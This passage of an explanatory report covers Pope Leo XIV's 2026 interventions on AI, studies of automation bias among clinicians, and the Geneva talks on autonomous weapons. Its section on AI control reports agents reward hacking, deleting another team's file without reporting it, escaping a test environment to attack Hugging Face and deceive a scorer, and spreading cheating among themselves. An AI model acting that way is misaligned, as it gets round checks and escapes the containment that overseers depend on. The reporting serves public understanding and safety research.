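In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) found something similar with citations. They asked 46 physicians in dermatology to answer questions alone, then showed them an AI program's answers with sources and let them reconsider. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

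The results were worse when the program was wrong and the physician had been right. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the citations supported the program's answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, but the difference is large, and it is worrying because a conscientious person would check a machine by reading its sources.

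The physicians might have scored higher by accepting every answer the program gave. The program's accuracy works out at 87.5% on the 192 questions for which three physicians rated the citations. The physicians scored 82.6%, but on a larger set of questions, so the comparison is rough. *AI Consilium* also summarises a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, in which doctors with AI diagnosed better than doctors with conventional resources but were not clearly better than the AI alone.

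Written cases overstate the machine's ability, because somebody has already examined the patient and picked out what matters. Still, these results should trouble anyone who defends human control only because it prevents mistakes, though Leo has other reasons for wanting it.

### Studies that found little or no effect

Two medical trials from 2026 were more reassuring. In one, described in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, pathologists examined lung samples with and without an AI model's predictions. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations. The researchers counted 12 observations, 0.2% of the total, in which a pathologist made a diagnosis worse by adopting a wrong prediction.

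The 0.2% is so low partly because the model was rarely wrong. Twelve out of 120, or one wrong prediction in ten, is a better measure of how well the pathologists checked the model. They still did far better than the radiologists in the mammogram experiment, perhaps because they were more careful or because the model's mistakes were easier to spot.

The other trial, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, took place in real consultations. Researchers could do no better than chance at telling the clinical notes of physicians whose patients had used the chatbot from those of physicians whose patients had not. They also found no sign that the physicians simply copied the chatbot's assessments. This evidence is indirect, because similar notes do not show what a physician would do if the chatbot were badly wrong.

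Automation bias is common but varies a great deal, so an army or hospital cannot assume that its staff resemble either the cadets or the radiologists.

### Whether doctors lose the skill to check

A person can catch a machine's mistakes only if she can do the work herself, or at least recognise bad work. If the machine does the work for years, she may lose that ability.

The most cited evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths that may turn into cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, examined 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 doctors in Poland had performed without AI, some before their clinics introduced it and some after. The doctors found such a growth in 28.4% of the earlier colonoscopies and 22.4% of the later ones.

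The doctors may have come to rely on the software to point things out. But the researchers did not assign colonoscopies to the two periods at random, so the patients or the doctors' workload may also have changed.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The less experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 31.9% of patients at first, 39.5% with AI and 36.3% after it was removed. The experienced doctors' rate stayed between 26.7% and 28.3%. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change from the first period to the last in either group.

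The doctors used AI for a fairly short time, typically about 100 colonoscopies each, and three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer afterwards. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that learning with AI improved trainees' later work, though they studied only six doctors. Loss of skill is a reasonable worry, especially after years of using AI, but the evidence for it is weak. Nobody seems to have made a similar comparison for officers who approve targets or officials who review benefits.

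### Green's argument against relying on oversight

Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, thinks that rules requiring human oversight can do harm even where they look sensible. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, proposals and other policy documents. He argues that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require, because they defer to an algorithm's bad advice and override its good advice. As a result, he argues, the policies reassure the public without protecting it, and governments adopt systems they would otherwise have had to fix or reject.

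Green's best example is a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court judgment that let judges consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether an offender will commit another crime, as long as they kept their discretion over the sentence. The court upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed it even without the score. Green points out that there is no reason to use the score if it may not change a sentence. If it may, he argues, the judge's discretion does not adequately address the court's own doubts about the score's accuracy.

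Human oversight also shifts blame onto the people who use a system and away from those who supplied or adopted it. Detroit police once arrested a Black man because facial recognition software had wrongly matched him to a suspect. The companies that produced the system and the police chief both blamed the investigators. The chief called it "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief and the companies had put the software into use, and the chief had admitted that it was wrong 96% of the time.

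The investigators did work badly. But the person who approves a machine's choice often has the least power over it and is easy to blame. If an officer approves a machine's choice of the wrong man after 20 seconds, the officer can be identified at once, while the commanders who set that pace may never have to explain it.

Green wants to shift the burden to institutions. Before using an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable and show by experiment that the people overseeing the algorithm can do that job. The public would then have to review and approve the plan. For decisions that need a lot of individual judgment, he would bar unreliable algorithms, even with a human supervisor.

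His claim that people cannot oversee algorithms now looks somewhat too strong, because the pathologists resisted most of the bad predictions they saw and the dermatologists improved with help. But the argument about legitimacy does not depend entirely on how well people check, because even a perfect supervisor would only make an unjust system more accurate. Officials at the Dutch tax office checked the claims that its program flagged, but it was still unfair to raise a parent's risk score for being foreign.

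### What might make approval worth more

Reformers have proposed several ways of turning approval into a real decision, and researchers have tested them unevenly.

| Remedy | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Judging before seeing the advice | Several experiments, mostly favourable | Gives up much of the time saved |
| Minimum review time | Apparently none | People can wait without thinking |
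| Recorded reasons | In use, but little evaluation | Can discourage disagreement |
| Power to refuse | Court data, mostly discouraging | People often refuse good advice |
| Appeal | Reversal rates, no good experiments | Few people appeal, and some harm comes first |

The remedy with the best support is to have people commit to a preliminary answer before they see the algorithm's suggestion. In experiments that Green cites, people who had to do this worked better with the algorithm. It does not eliminate the problem, because the dermatologists and the cadets all answered first and some still switched from right answers to wrong ones. It may not always be necessary either, since doctors in Everett's trial improved whether the AI's opinion came before or after their own.

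For an army, judging first would mean that an analyst examines the intelligence on a man without knowing the program's conclusion about him. The IDF says it requires roughly this kind of independent examination.

A minimum review time would probably help mainly by limiting how many cases an office could approve. At ten minutes per target, approving 1,000 strikes a day would require at least 21 officers doing nothing else for eight hours. Reviewers need more than 20 seconds to be careful, although the Pakistani physicians show that having plenty of time does not make people careful.

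Recording reasons would support the traceable decisions that Leo asks for, but it matters who has to give them. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses a program to screen reports of child neglect, and staff who override it must give written reasons and get a supervisor's approval. This makes agreeing with the program less work than overriding it, which gives a tired official one more reason to agree. For irreversible decisions, it would be better to require reasons from anyone who approves the machine's choice.

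Most people in these jobs can already reject a machine's recommendation, at least formally. American judges often do, but frequently to detain defendants whom the algorithm would release, and they have often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Frequent disagreement does not prove real oversight, though some policies treat it as proof, because an official could simply reject every fifth recommendation at random.

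An appeal can correct the result for the person who makes it, but it does not improve the original approval. If the families suing UnitedHealth are right that about 0.2% of patients appeal, appeals correct very few results there.

### Control that is effective, self-aware and responsible

The experiments bear most directly on the word "effective". When the program contradicted a dermatologist's right answer with a wrong one, the dermatologist kept the right answer about 65% of the time. That is much better than always accepting the program's answer, but few people would accept that rate for a decision to kill. Leo did not specify an acceptable rate, and he would probably dislike the idea of setting one.

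Leo's requirement that control be "self-aware" presumably means that people should know what they are doing and how far the machine is influencing them. This may be the hardest requirement to meet, because according to Green people often give more weight to whatever an algorithm emphasises without noticing. The officer who told Abraham that he added nothing was more self-aware than a physician who reads a misleading citation and believes he has checked the answer. But the officer's control was not effective, so he would still fail Leo's test.

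A person has responsible control over a machine's choice only if they have enough time, information and authority to refuse it. Someone who lacked these can still be punished for approving a target, but they cannot explain why it was the right one and have no power to change the system that chose it.

Armies and public offices could test how well their staff check a machine's choices by adding known mistakes to the cases they review and counting how many they catch. If the staff approve most of the mistakes, the machine is making the decisions. Airports already test baggage screeners this way, by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images. A benefits office could use invented claimants, and an army could use invented targets in training.

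## Whether increasingly capable AI can be kept under control

A program that suggests targets produces a list and then stops until somebody acts on it. On 28 August, Leo also asked whether people will still be able to control AI as it develops. The answer depends on whether people understand the systems, whether the systems follow instructions, and whether institutions can keep up.

### Whether people understand the systems

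In paragraph 98 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo wrote that AI is more "cultivated" than "built". Olah made nearly the same point when he helped present the encyclical. This accurately describes how companies make language models such as ChatGPT and Claude.

Engineers make a language model by writing a training procedure, rather than writing its rules as they would for a conventional program. They start with a network of billions of adjustable numbers, set roughly at random. The training program gives the network part of a text, compares its prediction of the next word with the real one, and adjusts the numbers slightly to make the right word more likely. It repeats this over trillions of words. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, the network attempts tasks such as fixing faulty code, and the training program adjusts the numbers to favour whatever scored well.

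Engineers choose the texts, tasks and scoring used to train a language model, but they don't choose the numbers that make up the finished model. Someone with the finished file can read every number and still not know what the system will do. Robodebt's error was a division by 26, which an accountant could have found by reading the rules. If a language model wrongly refused someone a benefit, there would be no such rule to find. Researchers like Olah have found many patterns inside the network that correspond to particular ideas, but they can explain only part of what a model does.

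If human control requires a person to fully understand what a system is doing, nobody fully controls a large language model today. That requirement may be too strict, because doctors gave general anaesthetics for more than a century without knowing quite how they worked, relying on experience and testing.

But testing is less reassuring for AI than for drugs. A drug stays the same after its trial, while AI companies replace their models every few months. A model, unlike a drug, can also learn to pass its tests. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught a model to do well on tests of its good behaviour.

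Poor understanding also makes it easier to blame the machine. On 30 October Leo criticised proposals to give AI systems legal personhood, saying they could leave people who suffer harm facing "a faceless entity" (Silverman, 2026, *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks*).

### Whether the systems follow instructions

On 1 December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One test measures how often AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, cheat on ordinary work. In this cheating, which researchers call reward hacking, an agent gets past the check on its work without doing the work properly, or finishes a task by doing something it should not.

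*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was assigned to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

Gray Swan put 20 models through 25 scenarios and averaged the share of runs in which each one cheated. These are some of the results:

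| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The figures are uncertain. The plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences may be due to chance, but the difference between the best and worst results is far too large for that. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, although it pays for the public ones itself.

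That difference is partly good news, because if some models hardly ever cheat, cheating is not an unavoidable feature of capable AI and developers can reduce it. The UK's AI Security Institute reached a similar conclusion from its tests of hacking skills, in which a model has to find a hidden code inside a simulated network while following set rules. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tried to break the rules some of the time, but the more capable ones did not do so more often. The institute thinks how a company trains a model matters a great deal.

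Even at this low rate, a company that gave the best model 10,000 tasks a day, all as tempting as Gray Swan's, should expect it to cheat about 80 times a day. Cheating at the same rate can also do more damage as models become more capable. In one of the institute's tests, a mistake in the set-up made the task impossible, and the model tried to get into the institute's own testing systems from outside. It did no damage, but the institute acknowledged that the attempt could have succeeded against less secure systems.

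These tests measure whether an agent takes forbidden shortcuts to a goal it was given. They do not measure whether a system would resist being switched off or pursue its own aims, which is what many people imagine when they hear of humanity losing control. They also do not cover ordinary errors, so a model that scored 0% on cheating could still mistake a tractor for a tank.

Agents that behave well alone may also behave badly in groups. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, based on six leading models, that could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When the record was empty and the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would count, 33% cheated. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% did. After seeing an AI reviewer reject the cheat, 34% still cheated. The cheating also carried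 over to new problems, on which 70% of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

In July, six weeks before Leo spoke, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Faisal, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages as they looked for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small. The agents were trying to get a good score. Nobody had asked them to attack the company, and they were not pursuing a grand plan of their own.

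The institute lists military decision-making among the fields where cheating could do serious harm. For example, an army might train a targeting program by rewarding it when officers approve the targets it proposes. The easiest way for the program to score well would be to propose whatever tired officers tend to approve, whether or not the targets are proper, so an officer's approval would no longer be a reliable check.

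### Whether progress outruns institutions

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because of its growing ability to help build the next generation of AI. He has access to evidence that outsiders lack, but he also has a financial interest in the technology.

Cotra, who works on investigations for the evaluation group METR, also sees an apparent acceleration. She notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported slowing some training to improve safety after a series of incidents where models misbehaved. Competing companies would be unlikely to do that unless they thought their safeguards had fallen behind.

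Public institutions are slow even with simple technology. In Australia, computers kept cancelling jobseekers' benefits for more than two years after Parliament had changed the law. The Pentagon had 90 days to revise its directive on autonomous weapons and apparently missed the deadline.

Faster regulation would not solve the whole problem, because regulators would still not know what to measure. Cotra writes that there is no settled method for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. She finds companies' safety claims too vague to verify or disprove, and wants independent investigators to publish the evidence behind their conclusions so that other scientists can check it.

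Faster AI progress does not necessarily reduce control. A more capable model might be easier to control if it understood instructions better. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated much less often in Gray Swan's tests than the earlier Claude Opus 5.

### The people who want to slow down

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September after three years there. He accused both companies of racing towards "self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at almost everything. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) put the audience for his posts at 100 million. Anthropic answered that it had been open about the risks and that its models have some of the strongest safeguards in the industry. Both sides could be right, because even the industry's strongest safeguards may be too weak.

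Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, also backed slower development. According to Silverman, Altman warned that AI could go "very badly" if humanity lost control of the future to it, or if one person or company ended up with too much power.

In mid-September, Amodei proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do at once. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. He thinks slowing down to gain an extra year or two would be very useful now, because today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can study. In his view, a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones.

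In a second essay in November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected a pause, calling stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Military planners use the same argument about competition, and in both cases it could justify continuing indefinitely. Amodei proposes seeking agreement on limits, but such an agreement would depend heavily on whether the parties can verify that the others are keeping to it.

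Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that an unrestrained race is dangerous but asked who should set the pace. He pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in the lead may be sincere in proposing that everyone slow down, but it would also keep its lead if they did.

### The people who are less worried

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think much of this debate starts from a mistaken view of AI. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI with electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal, but over decades. Even after a better model is released, a hospital or a tax office must still buy it, test it, retrain staff and settle who is liable. They expect this delay to give people time to develop ordinary controls, such as audits, restricted permissions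 and off switches. They also fear that drastic measures against superintelligence would concentrate control of AI in a few hands.

Medicine fits their view quite well, since doctors still make most diagnoses years after regulators first approved a program to work without a doctor. The Hugging Face attack fits it less well, because the agents needed only internet access to reach their target, so slow adoption did not hold them back. Narayanan and Kapoor also left military AI out of their analysis, and armies at war adopt new weapons much faster than hospitals adopt software.

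The Trump administration is the most optimistic. In September the President ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official communications because he thought it better reflected the technology's potential. The order does not address the risks, but the administration has shown some concern about them. Amodei notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated steps similar to his plan for outside evaluators.

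### What Leo has said about a pause

*What Pope Leo has said about an 'A.I. pause'* (Wysocki, 2026), published in the Jesuit magazine *America*, described Leo as talking about a pause long before the September argument. In August, though, he defended slower adoption, which would not necessarily slow development, since a hospital could delay adopting an AI program for a year while its maker trained three successors.

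Leo's remarks on 30 October went somewhat further. He said that people have a responsibility to guide AI, change it and "when necessary, reject its applications". He also valued a reliable system that serves people above a very powerful one whose consequences nobody can adequately foresee or control. The first remark is again about uses, but the second could also apply to development. A company that accepted it would hold back a model it could not predict, however well the model did in tests, which is close to Amodei's idea of pacing.

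Leo did not ask companies to stop training models in either August speech. When he said in October that AI must be "disarmed", he was talking about human oversight and autonomous weapons. He has given no date, no limit on computing power and no test that companies must pass before continuing.

### Who chooses the values

To researchers, alignment means making an AI system pursue what people intend. In paragraph 107 of the encyclical, Leo argues that aligning AI with human values is not enough if a few people choose those values.

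For example, a benefits office might use a model that perfectly follows its developer's principles, including the view that preventing fraud matters more than sparing honest claimants a delay. Thousands of claimants would then wait longer for their money because of a judgment that neither they nor their parliament made, and every other office that bought the model would adopt the same judgment.

Alignment researchers usually reply that choosing an AI's values and making the AI follow them are separate problems, and that the second, technical problem has to be solved whoever chooses the values. An agent that cheats in most of its runs would depart from values citizens chose in a perfectly fair vote as readily as from a billionaire's. This is true, but Leo can accept it and still hold that alignment is not enough.

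Some researchers have also worked on the second problem. The philosopher Iason Gabriel, of Google DeepMind, argued in 2020 that the task is to find fair principles that people could endorse despite their moral disagreements, rather than to discover the one true morality. In 2023 Anthropic had about 1,000 Americans help write principles for an experimental model. This was a real attempt to involve more people in the choice, but the company designed the exercise and could ignore the result.

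Solving the technical problem of control would make Leo's objection more pressing, because an AI system that obeys perfectly gives its owner a great deal of power, which an uncontrollable one can't reliably do. Altman's warning covered both the danger of uncontrollable AI and the power that controllable AI would give its owner. In October, Leo called for international institutions with shared standards and independent oversight, through which people could examine and challenge decisions about how companies develop AI. This would require the evidence that Cotra wants published, since people can't challenge a decision without knowing what the company knew.

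### A machine that obeys perfectly

If researchers solved the problem of control, an army could have a drone that never cheats, whose makers can explain everything it does, and which its commander can stop at any moment. If the commander ordered it to kill the enemy soldiers in a valley and it found eleven, it would kill only those eleven.

Leo would still forbid this, because even an obedient machine has no conscience and cannot recognise another as a person. As with the drone that picked out a truck, no person considered these eleven before they died. His October appeal to governments to move towards banning lethal autonomous weapons also concerned such weapons in general, not just unreliable ones.

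Perfect obedience would also remove the safeguard of soldiers who refuse to take part in a massacre.

However, the ban on lethal decisions would not settle whether AI can be kept under control. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months, a swarm like the one in July, but more capable, could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It might do so even if no one had entrusted it with a decision about a life.

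## What governments have done since the warning

Leo XIV made no direct request of governments in August, but by the end of October he had asked them to move towards a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. In November, governments met in Geneva and agreed to work on the subject for two more years. Much of what governments have done about AI since the warning began before it, so his influence is hard to judge.

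### From a general warning to a request

On 24 September Leo received the Pontifical Academy of Sciences, whose members advise the Vatican on scientific questions. In his speech, *Membri della Pontificia Accademia delle Scienze* (Leo XIV, 2026), he was fairly hopeful about AI and expected it to help with medicine, food and energy. He warned that autonomous weapons could endanger international peace if states developed or used them without adequate safeguards and human control. This warning is milder than the rule in his encyclical because it suggests that a well-supervised autonomous weapon might be acceptable.

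The next day he spoke in Paris, this time to governments, at the headquarters of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. The official text, Leo XIV (2026), in *Viaggio Apostolico in Francia*, opens by greeting the representatives of member states. The Holy See has had an observer mission at UNESCO since 1952. Silverman quotes the Pope as telling the representatives that technology must not become "yet another instrument of domination and injustice". He also saw a paradox in a society that readily credits computers with intelligence but struggles to recognise the dignity of human beings.

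Leo made his request about weapons on 30 October at the Vatican, to a conference on the future of AI. The Pontifical Academy for Life had organised it with the Future of Life Institute, according to Kathpress' *Leo XIV. drängt auf internationale Regeln für Künstliche Intelligenz*. The institute is an American nonprofit best known for a 2023 open letter that asked AI labs to pause training their most powerful models for six months. It also campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, so Leo was speaking partly to people who already agreed with him, as he had in August. He told them that he sensed a shared unease about AI and that not enough was being done.

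This time, Leo XIV gave examples, telling the conference that a person whose name goes on a list of suspects or into a border-control database risks being reduced to a piece of data. (Kathpress uses the German for "target list" instead of "list of suspects", which sounds more like war than policing.) He said that decisions about human life, freedom and the use of force must always remain under effective, informed and responsible human control, and encouraged the states due to meet in Geneva to take "concrete steps toward banning lethal autonomous weapons".

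This is the closest Leo came to the demand Hale's headline attributed to him in August. But it covered only one class of weapon, and he "encouraged" governments, whereas in the headline he ordered them.

The October wording also leaves room for delegation. Leo said that certain decisions must never be delegated, but human control does not require a person to make each decision, as with the supervised drones. By adding freedom to the list, however, he included detention and bail, which the encyclical's rule on lethal or irreversible decisions may not cover.

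### Legal personhood for machines

In the same speech, Leo opposed giving AI systems rights or legal personhood, the status that lets a company own property and be sued. Governments have shown little interest in doing so. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most sophisticated robots might one day become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause, but the European Commission never proposed such a law. Idaho and Utah have since passed laws that rule out personhood for AI.

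Leo's worry about a "faceless entity" makes some sense, since a claimant who won a case against an AI benefits program would collect nothing if the program owned nothing. But companies are legal persons too, and people sue them successfully every day because companies have money and directors. A legislature could require an AI "person" to carry insurance, which might even get victims paid faster. The objection is strongest against a form of personhood that frees the AI's makers and owners from liability, which some of them would presumably lobby for.

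### The road to Geneva

The 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, including the Holy See, hold a review conference every five years. In 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, Mirjana Spoljaric, asked states to conclude a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026.

The UN and the Red Cross repeated the call in August, with that deadline about to pass. They warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", meaning machines targeting people autonomously, and called the November conference the clearest path to a treaty. Their appeal cannot have been a response to the Pope's address to the administrators, because the Irish Times published *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) on 25 August, three days before he gave it.

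The treaty's expert group adopted its final report on 3 September, six days after the address. Magnus Løvold, who covers these talks in a newsletter and wants a treaty, thought the United States and Russia had greatly weakened the report. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) is the most detailed account of what happened next.

The conference opened on Monday 16 November, and Russia immediately blocked the agenda. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) attributes this to a dispute over the rights of observers, who attend without taking part in decisions. The procedural dispute used up time in a five-day meeting.

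By the middle of the week, most governments had come out for binding rules on autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for such rules, counts 98 in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist, a legal news service, describes the 98 more cautiously as "supporting or open to" negotiations, and a government that is open to negotiating may still dislike the treaty that results. Even so, if all 98 are parties to the convention, they make up about 77% of its members.

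Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the group. It had a majority, but the convention works by consensus, so one government can block the rest.

### What the two sides disagreed about

Russia argued that the existing laws of war already govern autonomous weapons. Those laws require attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. Using a weapon that cannot meet these requirements is already illegal, so a new treaty would seem to add nothing.

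The majority replied that nobody wrote those laws with automated targeting in mind. This seems right, if incomplete. The laws specify the result a commander must try to achieve, but not how much he must know about a particular target or how long a weapon may search by itself after he launches it. Two armies could answer those questions very differently and both claim to be obeying the law.

The United States preferred voluntary norms. It proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, according to The Science Diplomat, a newsletter on UN affairs.

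A possible defence of the American approach is that the countries with the most advanced weapons might accept voluntary norms sooner than a treaty. But voluntary norms do little to ease the fear that the other side will cheat, which drives the competition. A treaty without good verification would have the same problem, and checking whether a drone's software needs a human operator is much harder than counting missiles.

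### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The proposal that most states backed would have started negotiations on a binding protocol, to finish by 2028. About a dozen wanted to finish in one year. Løvold followed the wording as it weakened:

| When | What was on the table |
|---|---|
| Earlier in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, but with every operative part in brackets, meaning not agreed |
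| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", largely to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | An instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate" instead of "negotiate", with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

Nobody seemed to know what a "framework protocol" was. Russia's head of delegation reportedly insisted that he had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations, and Russia refused the word "negotiate" in the last hours. The United States had also worked to weaken the text, and Løvold and Jurist blame both countries for the result.

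Under the final text, the expert group has 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument by consensus. States will then decide whether it will be binding, and any party, including Russia and the United States, can veto it at that point.

Switzerland, whose ambassador Julien Thöni chaired the conference, called this "a significant step forward" in a press release that Ziegler (2026) reposted in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. The Red Cross committee regretted that states had failed to agree on a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which had helped organise the October conference at the Vatican, called the outcome "an empty agreement".

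The critics have the stronger argument. After more than a decade of talks, states put off the most important question and kept the voting rule that had prevented them from answering it. The Swiss do have a small point, because the experts' previous mandate, from 2023, was to formulate elements of an instrument, and now they are to write the instrument itself.

Løvold thinks states serious about a treaty will now have to pursue it outside the convention. This has worked before. When the convention's members could not agree to ban landmines, other governments wrote their own treaty in 1997, and they did the same for cluster bombs in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither, and several of Russia's neighbours have left the landmine treaty since 2025 because they fear an invasion. If the main military powers ignored a treaty on autonomous weapons, it could still make such weapons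 disreputable, but it would mostly bind the countries least likely to build them.

### What the Holy See asked for

The Holy See submitted a position paper dated 19 November, the Thursday of the conference, and took much of its argument from the encyclical. According to Catholic World Report's *Holy See to UN weapons conference* (2026), the Holy See used the wording of paragraph 200 to ask for human control of life-and-death decisions in war, and repeated Leo's argument that machines cannot make moral judgments.

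The diplomats connected this to the laws of war, which require an attacker to tell civilians from combatants and to weigh civilian deaths against military gain. They said both tasks need "unique and irreplaceable human virtues" (quoted in Spanish in InfoVaticana's *La Santa Sede pide en Ginebra prohibir las armas autónomas*, 2026). If they are right, an autonomous weapon cannot comply with existing law, however good its sensors are. The argument is useful in Geneva because it starts from Russia's premise that existing law applies and reaches the opposite conclusion. It is stronger for weighing deaths against military gain than for telling civilians from combatants, which is partly a question of fact.

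The Holy See also warned that opposing algorithms could interact in unforeseen ways and "trigger a rapid and uncontrollable escalation", according to Catholic Culture's *Holy See articulates position on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Something similar has happened in stock markets, when trading programs reacted to one another and prices collapsed within minutes. An exchange can halt trading and cancel some of the trades, but nobody can undo an air strike.

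It asked states to stop developing and using lethal autonomous weapons while they negotiate a treaty. It also asked that the treaty prohibit any that target people or can be expected to cause accidental human casualties, and regulate the others.

Like the Red Cross proposal, that permanent ban might still allow an autonomous weapon to attack a tank with a crew inside, which paragraph 198 of the encyclical would forbid. The moratorium would prohibit such attacks while it lasted.

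InfoVaticana points out that the Holy See has asked for a ban on these weapons for more than ten years. The Holy See also revived its 2021 proposal for an international organisation to oversee AI, and it could now cite an encyclical for both requests.

No other delegation appears to have cited the Pope, and neither Løvold nor Jurist mentions him. As a full party to the convention, the Holy See could have blocked the final text, as Russia blocked the earlier ones, but it let the text pass. A veto would have left the experts without even the weak mandate.

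### What the armed forces are building

On 30 November, nine days after the conference, an internal Pentagon memo set deadlines for a new Autonomous Warfare Command. DefenseScoop, which covers military technology, reported that the command is to unite the Pentagon's drone efforts and begin operating by 1 October 2027. On that date, the experts in Geneva will still have more than a year to work on their text.

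The plan may not be as bad as the name sounds. People pilot many military drones, and a command that buys and organises them could keep the pilots. But a command with its own budget and officers will have reasons to oppose a ban on its weapons, so governments would find it easier to agree on one before such commands exist. Russia and Ukraine, which are already trying out drones that choose their own targets, have the strongest reasons to keep them.

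### Anthropic's refusal

One limit on American autonomous weapons came from a supplier, the AI company Anthropic. The Pentagon had signed a contract with Anthropic in July 2025, worth up to $200 million, and used its model Claude on classified networks. Early in 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted AI companies to accept any lawful use of their models, but Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

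The Pentagon gave Anthropic until 27 February to drop them. Amodei, its chief executive, refused. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a risk to the military supply chain, a label intended for suppliers that an enemy might use for sabotage. The Iran war began the next day. The armed forces had six months to replace Claude and, by some accounts, were still using it to help suggest targets.

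Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation.

The Pentagon's best argument was that voters elect a government, not Anthropic, to decide how the country fights. It also maintained that existing law and policy already dealt with the company's concerns. The reply is that a company may decline to sell something, and that the government, which was free to buy from a competitor, went much further by punishing Anthropic.

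Amodei objected to autonomous weapons much less strongly than Leo did. He thought today's models were too unreliable to run fully autonomous weapons, but accepted that such weapons might one day be needed for national defence. Leo's objection, unlike Amodei's, would still apply if the models became reliable.

The dispute also complicates Leo's complaint in August that the State struggles to regulate AI tools in private hands. Here a private company tried to impose a limit that Leo would have welcomed, and the State used its power to remove it.

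### Whether the State "struggles to regulate"

Europe is the best evidence for Leo's complaint. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late, and industry had lobbied for more time.

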